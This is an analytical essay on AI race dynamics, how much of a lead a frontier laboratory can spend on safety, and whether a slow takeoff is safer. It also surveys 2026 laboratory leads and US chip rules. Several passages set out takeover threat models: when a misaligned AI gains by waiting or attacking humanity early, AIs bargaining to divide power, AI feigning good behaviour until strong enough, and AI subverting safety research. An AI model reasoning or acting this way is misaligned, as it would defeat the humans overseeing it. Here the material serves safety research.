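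In more elaborate versions, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the AGIs choose what to do, add more of them, and make each unsure whether it is ahead. An AGI that might be behind has more reason to defend itself, since another may already be preparing to attack. More rivals also make attacking less attractive, because the attacker has to beat all of them to win outright. Both changes make it more likely that several AGIs survive.

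Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom about the one-year takeoff with a six-month lead. In their model, faster progress at the end makes no difference, because a completed defence works however capable the attacker is. Bostrom's assumption seems more realistic, since a strong superintelligence could probably get past defences designed by an AI near human level. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff could matter if the chance of victory depended on relative capability. Their model is still a good reason not to treat speed as decisive on its own, because a leader also needs time to turn its lead into a victory.

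Even if several AGIs are safer than one, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that more projects should build them. More projects would shorten the time between one AGI and the next, but would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AGIs, or to find and disable them in time. They are more confident about tools that automatically find and fix weaknesses in software, which would help a follower defend itself against the leader and could make it harder for a misaligned AGI to disempower people.

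## How much time the leader can spare for safety

A leading project can use its lead to dominate its rivals, or it can spend some of that lead on safety. Its slack is the part of the lead that it can and will spend on safety without losing first place.

### Slack, rivals and duration

The leader's slack depends on how close its nearest rival is. If two developers are level, neither has any slack, because whichever stops will fall behind at once. A leader with ten rivals, all two years behind, has up to two years. Anyone who argues that a crowded race leaves no time for safety therefore has to show that the rivals are close behind.

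The length of the takeoff doesn't determine the amount of slack either. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and stops improving its AI, while the next project keeps going and takes as long over each stage as the leader did. The follower catches up after six months, whether the takeoff would have lasted one year or ten. If the leader works at half speed instead, the follower catches up after a year. Both choices use up the lead, so in a ten-year takeoff the leader may have to go through most of the transition with no slack, unless it pulls ahead again.

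A longer takeoff gives researchers more time to work on safety while progress continues. But if they find something alarming and want the company to pause until they understand it, the company can still pause for only six months.

### What a pause yields when AI does the research

If AI makes research five times faster, a six-month pause leaves time for as much research as thirty months did at the old pace. A lead of a few months could therefore be worth a lot late in a takeoff. This estimate can be wrong in several ways, though.

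One mistake is to measure the lead in the wrong units, as Kokotajlo once did when he confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose AI makes both the leader and the follower five times faster, and the follower is behind by what used to be six months of work. The follower will catch up in about five weeks. In that time the leader can do what used to be six months of work, so it gains nothing from the speed-up. The leader gets thirty months' worth of work only if the follower needs six calendar months to catch up, perhaps because the leader has kept its best research AI to itself.

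Some safety work may also not go any faster. Suppose a fifth of all safety work consists of long experiments that AI cannot shorten, and the rest speeds up fivefold. A project that used to take ten months now takes 3.6 months, with two for the experiments and 1.6 for everything else. The six-month pause then yields about 17 months of work instead of 30.

People must also be able to trust the safety research that AI systems produce. If the systems produce it at five times the old pace but people can check it at only twice the old pace, six months yields a year of checked work. A misaligned AI might even subvert the research, as MIRI's staff warned.

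### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects a team's willingness to be careful. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the danger. If it is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70 percent chance of working safely and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

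A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum ability, μ, determines how much a team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety. Dropping from full safety to none adds one point to a team's score. If abilities range from 0 to 10, one point rarely makes up for a difference in ability, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, it always does.

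Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by departing alone. The version in which every team knows every team's ability is the closest to the idea of slack. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ in ability and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team would have to go below s − Δ. Winning at that level would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore holds back as long as

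s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, its safety level equals its lead. At an enmity of one half, it can choose a safety level twice as high, because the second team has less reason to take risks. So in this model, slack depends on both how far behind the second team is and how much it would mind losing.

The number of teams does not appear in the condition, but adding teams is still dangerous because the top two abilities tend to be closer together when more are drawn at random. The average gap between them is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth of μ with five. Extra teams that were certain to be far behind would add no danger.

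The model has two other versions, one in which each team knows only its own ability and one in which no team knows even that. For full enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum ability (μ) | Teams | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
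| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams raises the risk when every team has full information or when none has any, except where the risk stays at zero. When each team knows only its own ability, extra teams raise the risk at low values of μ and lower it at high ones, as the last two rows show. In that version, only low-ability teams cut corners, and adding teams makes it less likely that one of them will win.

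According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's abilities. In the model, complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams, an enmity of one half and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent if both abilities are public and 56 percent if each team knows only its own. At high values of μ, private knowledge is safer. This is because a leader that knows its rivals' abilities cuts corners on safety whenever one of them is close, while a team that knows only its own ability does so when that ability is low, and such a team seldom wins.

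The model does not include time. A team's lead is a difference in score rather than a number of months, and each team chooses its safety level only once, so the results are not direct evidence about whether a longer takeoff is safer.

### Adding luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but limited the race to two states and allowed for luck. In their version,

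chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two states' scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows, the chance approaches certainty for whichever state is ahead, which is the case that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

Caution lowers a state's chance of winning more in a more decisive race. Suppose two states are evenly matched and one lowers its safety level by 0.1. If m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 percent, which is hardly worth the extra risk. If m is 10, its chance rises to 73 percent. Evenly matched rivals can therefore be somewhat cautious in a race that depends mostly on luck, even though neither has a lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an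 existing one, so an AI race is likely to be more dangerous if each generation of AI is mostly an improved version of the last.

The later model also supports a more favourable view of information. States that learn each other's abilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the reduction in competition has the larger effect unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' model, because its winner-takes-all rule makes the race as decisive as possible.

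Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. The more the loser's choices affect safety, the more dangerous the race becomes. A careful leader then protects the world less, and each state has more reason to leave caution to the other.

A long lead can even be dangerous if it makes a rival desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, examines when a state will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind waits until it has caught up before using the technology. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. With a very hostile rival, a year in which nobody could match the leader's technology might therefore still be dangerous.

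Fear of a disaster may not be enough to make a leader use its slack. In most risky investments, the case for waiting gets stronger as mistakes get more expensive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of coming second weakens that case when the winner gains a large advantage. Waiting also doesn't fully protect the leader, because a less careful rival could still cause a disaster that harms everyone. In the paper's model, competitors race however large the catastrophe would be. This result is bleaker than that of Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams sometimes take no risks. For instance, at full enmity, two teams that know nothing about their abilities choose complete safety once μ, the importance of ability relative to risk-taking, reaches 2.

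### Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorts possible situations by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment and how much time this provides, and describes a plan for each.

| Plan | Political conditions | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government secures a lead for safety work | One to three years |
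| C | The leading company is willing to spend its own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside the company has limited computing power and little institutional support | Almost none |

The time available for safety depends on something different in each plan. Plan A doesn't require anyone to be ahead, because projects that are level can all slow down if they agree to do so together. Plan B depends on the United States' lead over other countries. A company could not use that lead if an American rival were level with it, unless the government also held the rival back. In Plan C, the company needs a lead over every other project, including those in its own country.

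A company's lead can be the same under Plan C and Plan D. If its managers won't use that lead for safety, its safety team is in much the same position as a team at a company with no lead. Someone who wants to move from Plan D to Plan C might therefore do better to persuade the managers than to help the company get further ahead.

Greenblatt's ranges are in calendar time. If safety research were five times faster by then, the two to nine months of Plan C would produce as much work as ten months to almost four years at the old pace.

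### Leads in late 2026

There is little public evidence of how far apart Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. But the order of the companies can differ from the ranking of their released models, because the ranking leaves out unreleased ones. A leading company with a better unreleased model is further ahead than it looks, and a company that releases its models late is not as far behind as it looks.

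The gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download, is easier to estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) records when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each one's score on the Progress Index. The best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

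These figures rise by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real gap is longer.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. A leader that relied on the public tests might underestimate its lead by several months.

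The gap between open and closed models may also be closing on some abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of tasks they can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months even if no closed laboratory paused.

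These estimates are most useful for judging how long all the closed laboratories could stop together. If open-weight developers kept up their pace, they would match today's best public models in roughly three to ten months, depending on the measure. None of the estimates measures the leading laboratory's own slack. If OpenAI is level with Anthropic, Anthropic has no slack, however far behind Moonshot is.

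Followers might not keep up their pace, because some of it may come from distilling the leaders' models, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that a White House official said in July that Moonshot had distilled American models and used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, though Nvidia's chief disagreed. Distillation shortens the leader's lead, but a company that depends on it can catch up with the leader more easily than pass it. If the leader stopped, such a follower might slow down as it drew near.

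### The US rule on remote chip access

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could put Chinese laboratories further behind the leader. Earlier rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls says the new rule aims to stop companies from using remote access to get around those restrictions (BIS, 2026).

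According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power, and data centres that work as a linked system are added together. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

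The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot gave up a deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre soon after the US announced the rule. People familiar with the matter told the Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

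Longer intervals between major releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. A model that is two months behind at launch is eight months behind six months later and fourteen months behind after a year. Smaller updates in between would keep the lag below these figures. If the shortage of chips also made each new model weaker, the lag would be longer.

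Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but delayed it. One of the Business Times' sources said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times its size. If savings like this continue, Chinese laboratories will need fewer chips to keep up, and the rule will add less to the American lead.

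The rule could provide some of the lead that Greenblatt's Plan B requires. But it does not widen the gaps between American laboratories, so an American company in a close race with another would still have no time to spare.

### Spending an uncertain lead

A leader has to decide how long to pause without knowing exactly how long its lead is. Suppose it believes its lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to twelve months. The average is six months, but if it pauses that long, it has a 50 percent chance of losing first place. If it will accept only a 10 percent chance, it can pause for about five weeks.

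Better information would help this leader even if its expected lead stayed the same. If it learned that its lead was between five and seven months, it could pause for just over five months at the same 10 percent risk. But it might instead learn that its closest rival was only a week behind, leaving it almost no slack. A rival with the same information could also learn that it was close enough to win by cutting corners, as in the race models.

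The Manhattan Project shows how much this kind of uncertainty can matter. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the government favoured speed partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Germany was not close to a bomb, so the United States had slack that it didn't know about. Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build a bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

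AI companies have some of the same trouble. They can test their rivals' released models but not the private ones, and a theft or a leaked discovery could shorten a lead overnight. They also have to decide when to pause. If a company waits until its AI is more capable, it can study the system that worries it most and get more help from AI in studying it. But a lead of six months may have shrunk to one month by then, and the company may not find out until a rival releases something better.

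## Arguments that slow takeoff is more dangerous, one variable at a time

People have given several reasons why a slow takeoff could be more dangerous than a fast one, one of which is that rivals have time to close in on the leader. They are arguing against Cotton-Barratt and Ord's view in an August 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure takeoff from the first AI near human level to one that far exceeds people in almost all areas, and they give three reasons to hope that this takes years or decades instead of months or less.

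Before takeoff, safety researchers don't know what form AI will take. In a slow takeoff, they would have a much better idea of the threat, and their work might be several times as valuable. A second effect, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought might matter more, is that concern about AI would spread through society until it matched or exceeded concern about climate change. This could produce hundreds of times as much safety work as everyone had done before. Competitors would also have time to catch up, so power would be more likely to be spread among many projects.

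The hope for many projects is about the number of leaders, and a short takeoff could also have many. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say it isn't clear that having many projects would be good overall, though they think it would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one and leave the world less exposed to a single AI turning against people. Their other two reasons do depend on duration, and both assume that people would use the extra years for safety work.

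### Rivals who catch up and race

Addison (2021), in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, worries that it will be harder to persuade AI developers to pay for safety in a slow takeoff. A few small laboratories might do so if somebody persuaded the people in charge. But late in a slow takeoff, AI companies could be enormous and skilled at protecting their profits. If safe AI costs 10 percent more to build, Addison thinks a trillion-dollar company would pay the extra only under a lot of public pressure. A commenter, Mauricio, added that more companies would join the race if AI became useful earlier.

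This danger comes from close rivals and a lack of slack, and a short takeoff can have both.

Mauricio also doubted that companies would have reason to ignore safety. They want their products to work, and they want to employ talented people, some of whom care about safety. A slow takeoff leaves time for small accidents to frighten customers and regulators, and for companies to respond. It might also give one developer time to build a large lead through economies of scale. In a fast takeoff, customers and regulators would have little chance to apply pressure.

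How much competition matters also depends on how much time and computing power safety requires. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who joined the discussion, thought every company might agree to train for 1 percent longer. He was much less hopeful that they would agree to use 100 times the computing power and test for three more years. These replies answer the claim that a slow takeoff makes companies indifferent to safety, but a company whose rival is a week behind would still be under competitive pressure.

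Competition can also make a takeoff shorter. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several equal laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on improving AI. A laboratory that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it bears only part of the danger its speed adds. Gan adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the takeoff to get a "cumulative hazard." A laboratory will accept one more month of delay only if the month lowers this total by at least

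N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In Gan's example with three laboratories, the threshold is 8.3 percent a month. If one rule bound all three, the threshold would be r, or 0.25 percent a month, because none could get ahead of the others by hurrying.

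In the example, the takeoff lasts about 28 months with two racing laboratories, 18 with three and under 15 with four or five. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent to 75 and then 81 percent. Gan chose the settings to produce 18 months and 75 percent with three laboratories, so the direction of the change is more informative than the numbers. Adding laboratories makes this takeoff both faster and more dangerous, which is a problem for anyone who counts crowding as a danger of slow takeoff. Speed and danger may not always rise together, though. In another model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on the number of firms.

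### Complacency and dependence

The forum post *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* considers how people might react to living with capable AI for years. They might come to treat it like nuclear power and all accept that it needs strict safety measures, perhaps after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The post's author thinks it more plausible that they will dismiss the warnings as alarmist, since AI will have kept improving without a catastrophe.

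Their conclusion would be partly reasonable. Suppose they start out thinking three possibilities are equally likely: AI is harmless, each new generation has a 20 percent chance of causing a visible disaster, or AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. After ten generations without a disaster, the chance that AI is harmless should rise from 33 to 47 percent. The chance that it is waiting to take over should rise by the same amount, because such an AI would also have caused no disasters so far. The chance that AI is the visibly dangerous kind should fall to 5 percent.

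Gradual progress may also offer no obvious moment to stop and check. Physicists investigated Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere before the first nuclear test, and scientists examined fears about the particle collider at CERN. In both cases, a definite act might have caused the disaster. When risk mounts slowly, according to the post, researchers will take each small step without such a review. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that harms built up through many uses and decisions may never produce one event that reveals the whole process.

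Dependence is a separate problem. The forum post compares playing chess against a much stronger opponent, when people suspect that apparent blunders are traps, with using a calculator, when they never check the answers. If people come to treat AI like the calculator, they may not notice when it is subtly wrong, and they may also be unable to do without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of ways that people could lose control, describes an organisation that still has the legal authority and physical access to switch an AI system off but has no workable alternative to it.

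*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the best-known recent account of how small developments in AI could add up to a permanent loss of human control. It cites Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "boiling frog" scenario, in which AI-related harms slowly weaken economic and political structures until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out people challenging the AI systems. This is a large omission, since a long takeoff gives voters, workers and courts many chances to do so. Organisations can also limit their dependence by keeping independent fallback systems and human experts, and by rehearsing the switch to them. But these measures cost money every year, and a company is most likely to cut them after a long period without needing them.

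This argument depends partly on duration, because people need time to lose skills and reorganise their institutions around AI. It also depends on continuity, since a large jump could startle people out of their complacency. Neither is enough by itself. If a laboratory kept its systems private throughout a ten-year takeoff, the public could not come to depend on them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a long, public takeoff to spread concern, so they disagree with this argument about how people will respond to the same events.

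### Powerful AI sooner

Smooth progress may bring AGI sooner because useful early systems speed up research. People who want time to prepare could therefore prefer that AI stay weak for longer, even if it then improves abruptly.

This argument depends on the arrival date, so it applies only if the longer takeoff also begins sooner than the shorter one.

Even then, the longer takeoff could be better if a year of safety work reduces risk more once AGI exists. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. Suppose smooth progress makes takeoff begin four years sooner and last two years longer. By McAleese's guess, losing four years of research before takeoff raises the risk by about four points. The two added years of takeoff make up for this if research in each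 lowers the risk by two points, even though superintelligence still arrives two years earlier.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that safety work will go very fast for weeks or months once AGI-capable systems exist, because researchers can test those systems directly. He assumes it will then stay fairly fast for about a year, return to roughly its pre-AGI pace for several years, and eventually become very slow. He therefore often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

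If Bostrom has the order right, most of the benefit of a longer takeoff comes early, so stretching a takeoff from three months to two years would add far more safety than stretching it from eight years to ten. But his recommended pauses are short partly because he counts only the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die of ordinary causes while waiting for a superintelligence that might have saved them. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction could accept his account of safety research and still choose a much longer delay.

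### Many AIs with different goals

A slow takeoff might also give developers time to build many AIs with different goals. A misaligned AI that is still too weak to take over has a reason to wait until it is stronger. But it also has a reason to hurry if every new AI is a potential rival.

Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity today, and would then have to defeat every other AI in a contest that each AI is equally likely to win. Its overall chance of getting what it wants is its chance against humanity divided by the number of AIs. If it starts as the only AI, and its chance against humanity doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half, waiting three years raises its overall chance from 1 percent to 2.4 percent. If instead the number of AIs doubles every year while its chance against humanity grows by half, waiting three years lowers its overall chance to 0.4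 percent, so it does best to attack at once.

People would defeat most attacks by AIs this weak, but the attacks could still do great damage, and one might succeed by luck. If a hundred AIs each made an independent attempt with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63 percent. But a few failed attempts might also be the best warning people could get. Early rebellion is therefore dangerous if people ignore it or if there is a lot of it, and helpful if they learn from it in time.

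One reply is that AIs with different goals don't have to fight. They could agree to divide what they won according to their relative power, and then they would all have reason to wait. People would avoid the early attacks but also lose the warning those attacks would have given. It is unclear whether AIs could make such bargains, since each would have to trust the others not to strike first. If Hubinger is right that most advanced AIs will be very similar, they may have few conflicting goals to bargain over.

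Duration matters only indirectly here. A company that tried a new training method every month could produce a dozen AIs with different goals in a year, while a ten-year takeoff based on copies of one model might produce very few. One well-behaved AI would not necessarily remove the danger. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that an AI that respected human independence and curiosity might let people keep building AIs, any of which could be misaligned. The post still expects people to be better off with a benevolent AI first, since it could bargain with a hostile AI or defend people against it.

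### Twenty small steps or one leap

Small steps seem safer than a leap, but the same post warns that many small risks can add up to a large one. If each of n steps independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Twenty steps that each carry a 1 percent risk have a total risk of about 18 percent, and at 2 percent each the total is about 33 percent. A single leap with a 30 percent risk is more dangerous than the 1 percent series and less dangerous than the 2 percent series. Twenty steps match the leap when each carries a risk of about 1.8 percent. The number of steps matters as much as the risk of each one, since 36 steps at 1 percent are also slightly more dangerous than the leap.

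The best reply, which the post's author also gives, is that engineers who move in small steps catch more problems as they go. If the first step carries a 2 percent risk and each success lets engineers cut the next step's risk by a tenth, the total risk over twenty steps is about 16 percent, compared with 33 percent if every step carries a 2 percent risk.

The steps may not be independent, either. If all twenty systems share a flaw that would show up immediately, the first step tests for it and the later ones add little danger. If the flaw matters only once an AI is strong enough to take over, nineteen safe steps are little evidence that the twentieth is safe, and it could be nearly as dangerous as the leap.

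The formula does not include time, so twenty steps carry the same total risk over two years as over twenty years, unless people use the extra years to make each step safer.

### Byrnes on whether the extra years are enough

Byrnes points out that if takeoff lasts N years and the necessary safety research takes N + 1, the outcome is bad even if N is large. In his reply to Addison, he wrote that a hundred-year takeoff would be slow enough. Ten years might be enough if somebody immediately found a cheap and straightforward solution, but he thought it much more likely that people would need to start work in advance. Even after someone found a solution, it could take years or decades for every developer to accept and use it.

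Byrnes also thinks that elapsed time matters as well as the number of researchers, because arguments and evidence take time to develop. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agreed that doing work in sequence has some benefits, but expected the amount of extra work to outweigh them. If Byrnes is right, a hundredfold increase in researchers would achieve much less in a two-year takeoff than its size suggests.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how a delay that seems generous can be too short. In Gan's scenario, the takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, and fear of a rival limits the delay to another 12. Safety research must cut the last model's risk by a factor of about 57 to bring it under a limit of about 1 percent a month. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, that takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes,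 it takes more than 34 months, and no policy can meet both the limit and the deadline.

The N + 1 argument is weaker if unfinished safety work still helps. McAleese guesses that each year of work lowers the risk by one percentage point. Starting from a 50 percent risk, this implies that alignment would take about fifty years to solve, but ten years of work would still lower the risk to 40 percent. If only a complete solution lowers the risk, the same ten years would achieve nothing. So people can agree on how long a takeoff will last and how hard alignment is, but disagree about whether a few more years are worth having.

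### Lengthening the takeoff and nothing else

To isolate the effect of duration, suppose that only the time between AGI and superintelligence grows. The arrival date, the steps in capability, the number of leaders and their slack all stay the same, as do the number of AI systems and their goals.

In 2014, Bostrom distinguished state risks, which build up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from step risks, which come from a particular event, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Gan applies the distinction to AI. Spreading the same progress over more months gives existing systems more time to cause a disaster, but does not by itself change the danger of moving from one system to the next.

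Suppose a takeoff has ten steps that each carry a 2 percent risk, and living with the existing AI systems adds 1 percent a year. If the takeoff lasts two years, the total risk is about 20 percent. If it lasts ten years and nobody learns anything from the extra time, the total is 26 percent. If the extra time lets researchers halve the risk of each step, the total falls to 18 percent. For the ten-year takeoff to be no riskier than the two-year one, they have to cut the risk of each step to about 1.2 percent.

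Economists have reached opposite conclusions about speed partly because they make different assumptions about this learning. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models technology in general. It shows that if danger depends only on the level of technology, faster progress never raises the total risk and can lower it, because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. If the danger comes from a fixed series of experiments, doing them sooner doesn't change the total risk. But the paper also gives an example in which protective measures improve with time, however fast technology advances, and faster progress can turn a catastrophe that people might have avoided into a certainty.

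The case for a longer takeoff therefore depends on safety improving with time, which it does quickly in Gan's model of three laboratories. If the laboratories slow down together, so that none gains on the others, lengthening the takeoff from 18 months to 30 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, and a takeoff of 69 months lowers it to 6 percent. This is close to a test of duration alone, but the result depends heavily on the assumed productivity of safety research. Gan set that productivity to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project that regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research achieved nothing in the model, every extra month would add risk.

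Exposure to existing AI is an argument against slow takeoff that the original five leave out, so the table adds it.

| Argument against slow takeoff | Variable | Does it survive when only duration changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals catch up and race | Leaders and slack | No |
| People become complacent and dependent | Duration and continuity | Partly, since people have longer to become dependent but also longer to respond |
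| Powerful AI comes sooner | Arrival date | No |
| AIs with different goals rebel early | Number of systems | No |
| Many small steps each carry a risk | Number of steps | No |
| Existing AI has longer to cause harm | Duration | Yes |

A longer takeoff leaves people exposed for longer to the dangers of AI just short of AGI, which Bostrom says might include new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones and a major war. It also prolongs exposure to dangers that have nothing to do with AI and that an aligned superintelligence might remove. But McAleese puts the existential risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes at only about 0.0001 percent a year, one ten-thousandth of what he thinks a year of alignment research would gain.

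### Disputes that dissolve and disputes that remain

Some people who disagree about whether slow takeoff is safer don't disagree about duration. One may fear a race between five evenly matched companies, while another wants ten years to study AGI. Both could prefer a ten-year takeoff in which the companies slow down together. Someone who wants AGI to arrive late can also agree with someone who wants a long takeoff, because a takeoff can be both late and long.

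Other disputes are about variables other than speed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw advantages in a world with many powerful projects, while Addison feared that such projects would drag one another down. That disagreement would remain even if every takeoff lasted exactly five years. So would the choice between twenty small steps and one leap, which depends on the risk of each step and how much engineers learn from it.

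The remaining dispute about duration is whether safety improves faster than exposure adds danger. The technical question is how much protection a year of research provides and whether unfinished work counts. Gan notes that nobody has estimated how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. The dispute is also social, because a public that grows more alarmed each year will support more of this research, while one that grows more dependent on AI may resist any interruption.

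An argument that fails the test in the table can still be a good reason to reject a particular plan, because real methods of lengthening a takeoff change other things too. In an early example, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that AI modelled on the brain might be preferable because its opacity could slow its self-improvement, but they thought the same opacity would make it much harder to understand and control. Competition can also weaken a plan. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three laboratories, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

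## Two proposals for lengthening the transition

OpenAI in 2023 and the AI Futures Project in 2026 proposed ways to lengthen the takeoff, but they disagree about when it should begin. OpenAI's chief executive thought reaching AGI early would help make the takeoff slow, while the AI Futures Project wants governments to delay AGI and then hold AI near the level of human experts for years.

### OpenAI's case for early AGI

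In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sorted possible futures into four groups by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff after it is slow or fast. He wrote that "many of us" thought early AGI with a slow takeoff was safest. An early date seemed to make coordination easier. It also seemed likely to leave a smaller overhang, which would slow the takeoff and give people more time to learn about safety by experiment.

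An overhang is a stock of unused resources, usually computing power, that developers could apply all at once. Suppose that when AGI arrives, running one team of AI researchers takes a tenth of the world's AI chips, so developers can run ten teams at most. If the same AGI arrived when there were a thousand times as many chips, they could run ten thousand teams on the first day, and progress might speed up suddenly.

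Altman thought that even if takeoff started slowly, its final stages would go quickly, and that the leading companies would probably have to slow down together at critical moments. He also suggested that they might one day agree to limit how fast the computing power used to train new models could grow.

The most careful version of the argument is *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post on LessWrong. Its two writers did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the case. They reconstructed it from four premises:

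- A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
- Such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early.
- Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.
- People can get through an early, slow takeoff safely.

The premise about safety concerns both duration and continuity. A longer takeoff gives governments time to respond, and small steps make it more likely that developers can use each generation of models to align the next. The writers accepted that a slow takeoff would probably put powerful models in more hands. They thought an early arrival date would partly offset this by keeping the lead with the few Western companies that already had it.

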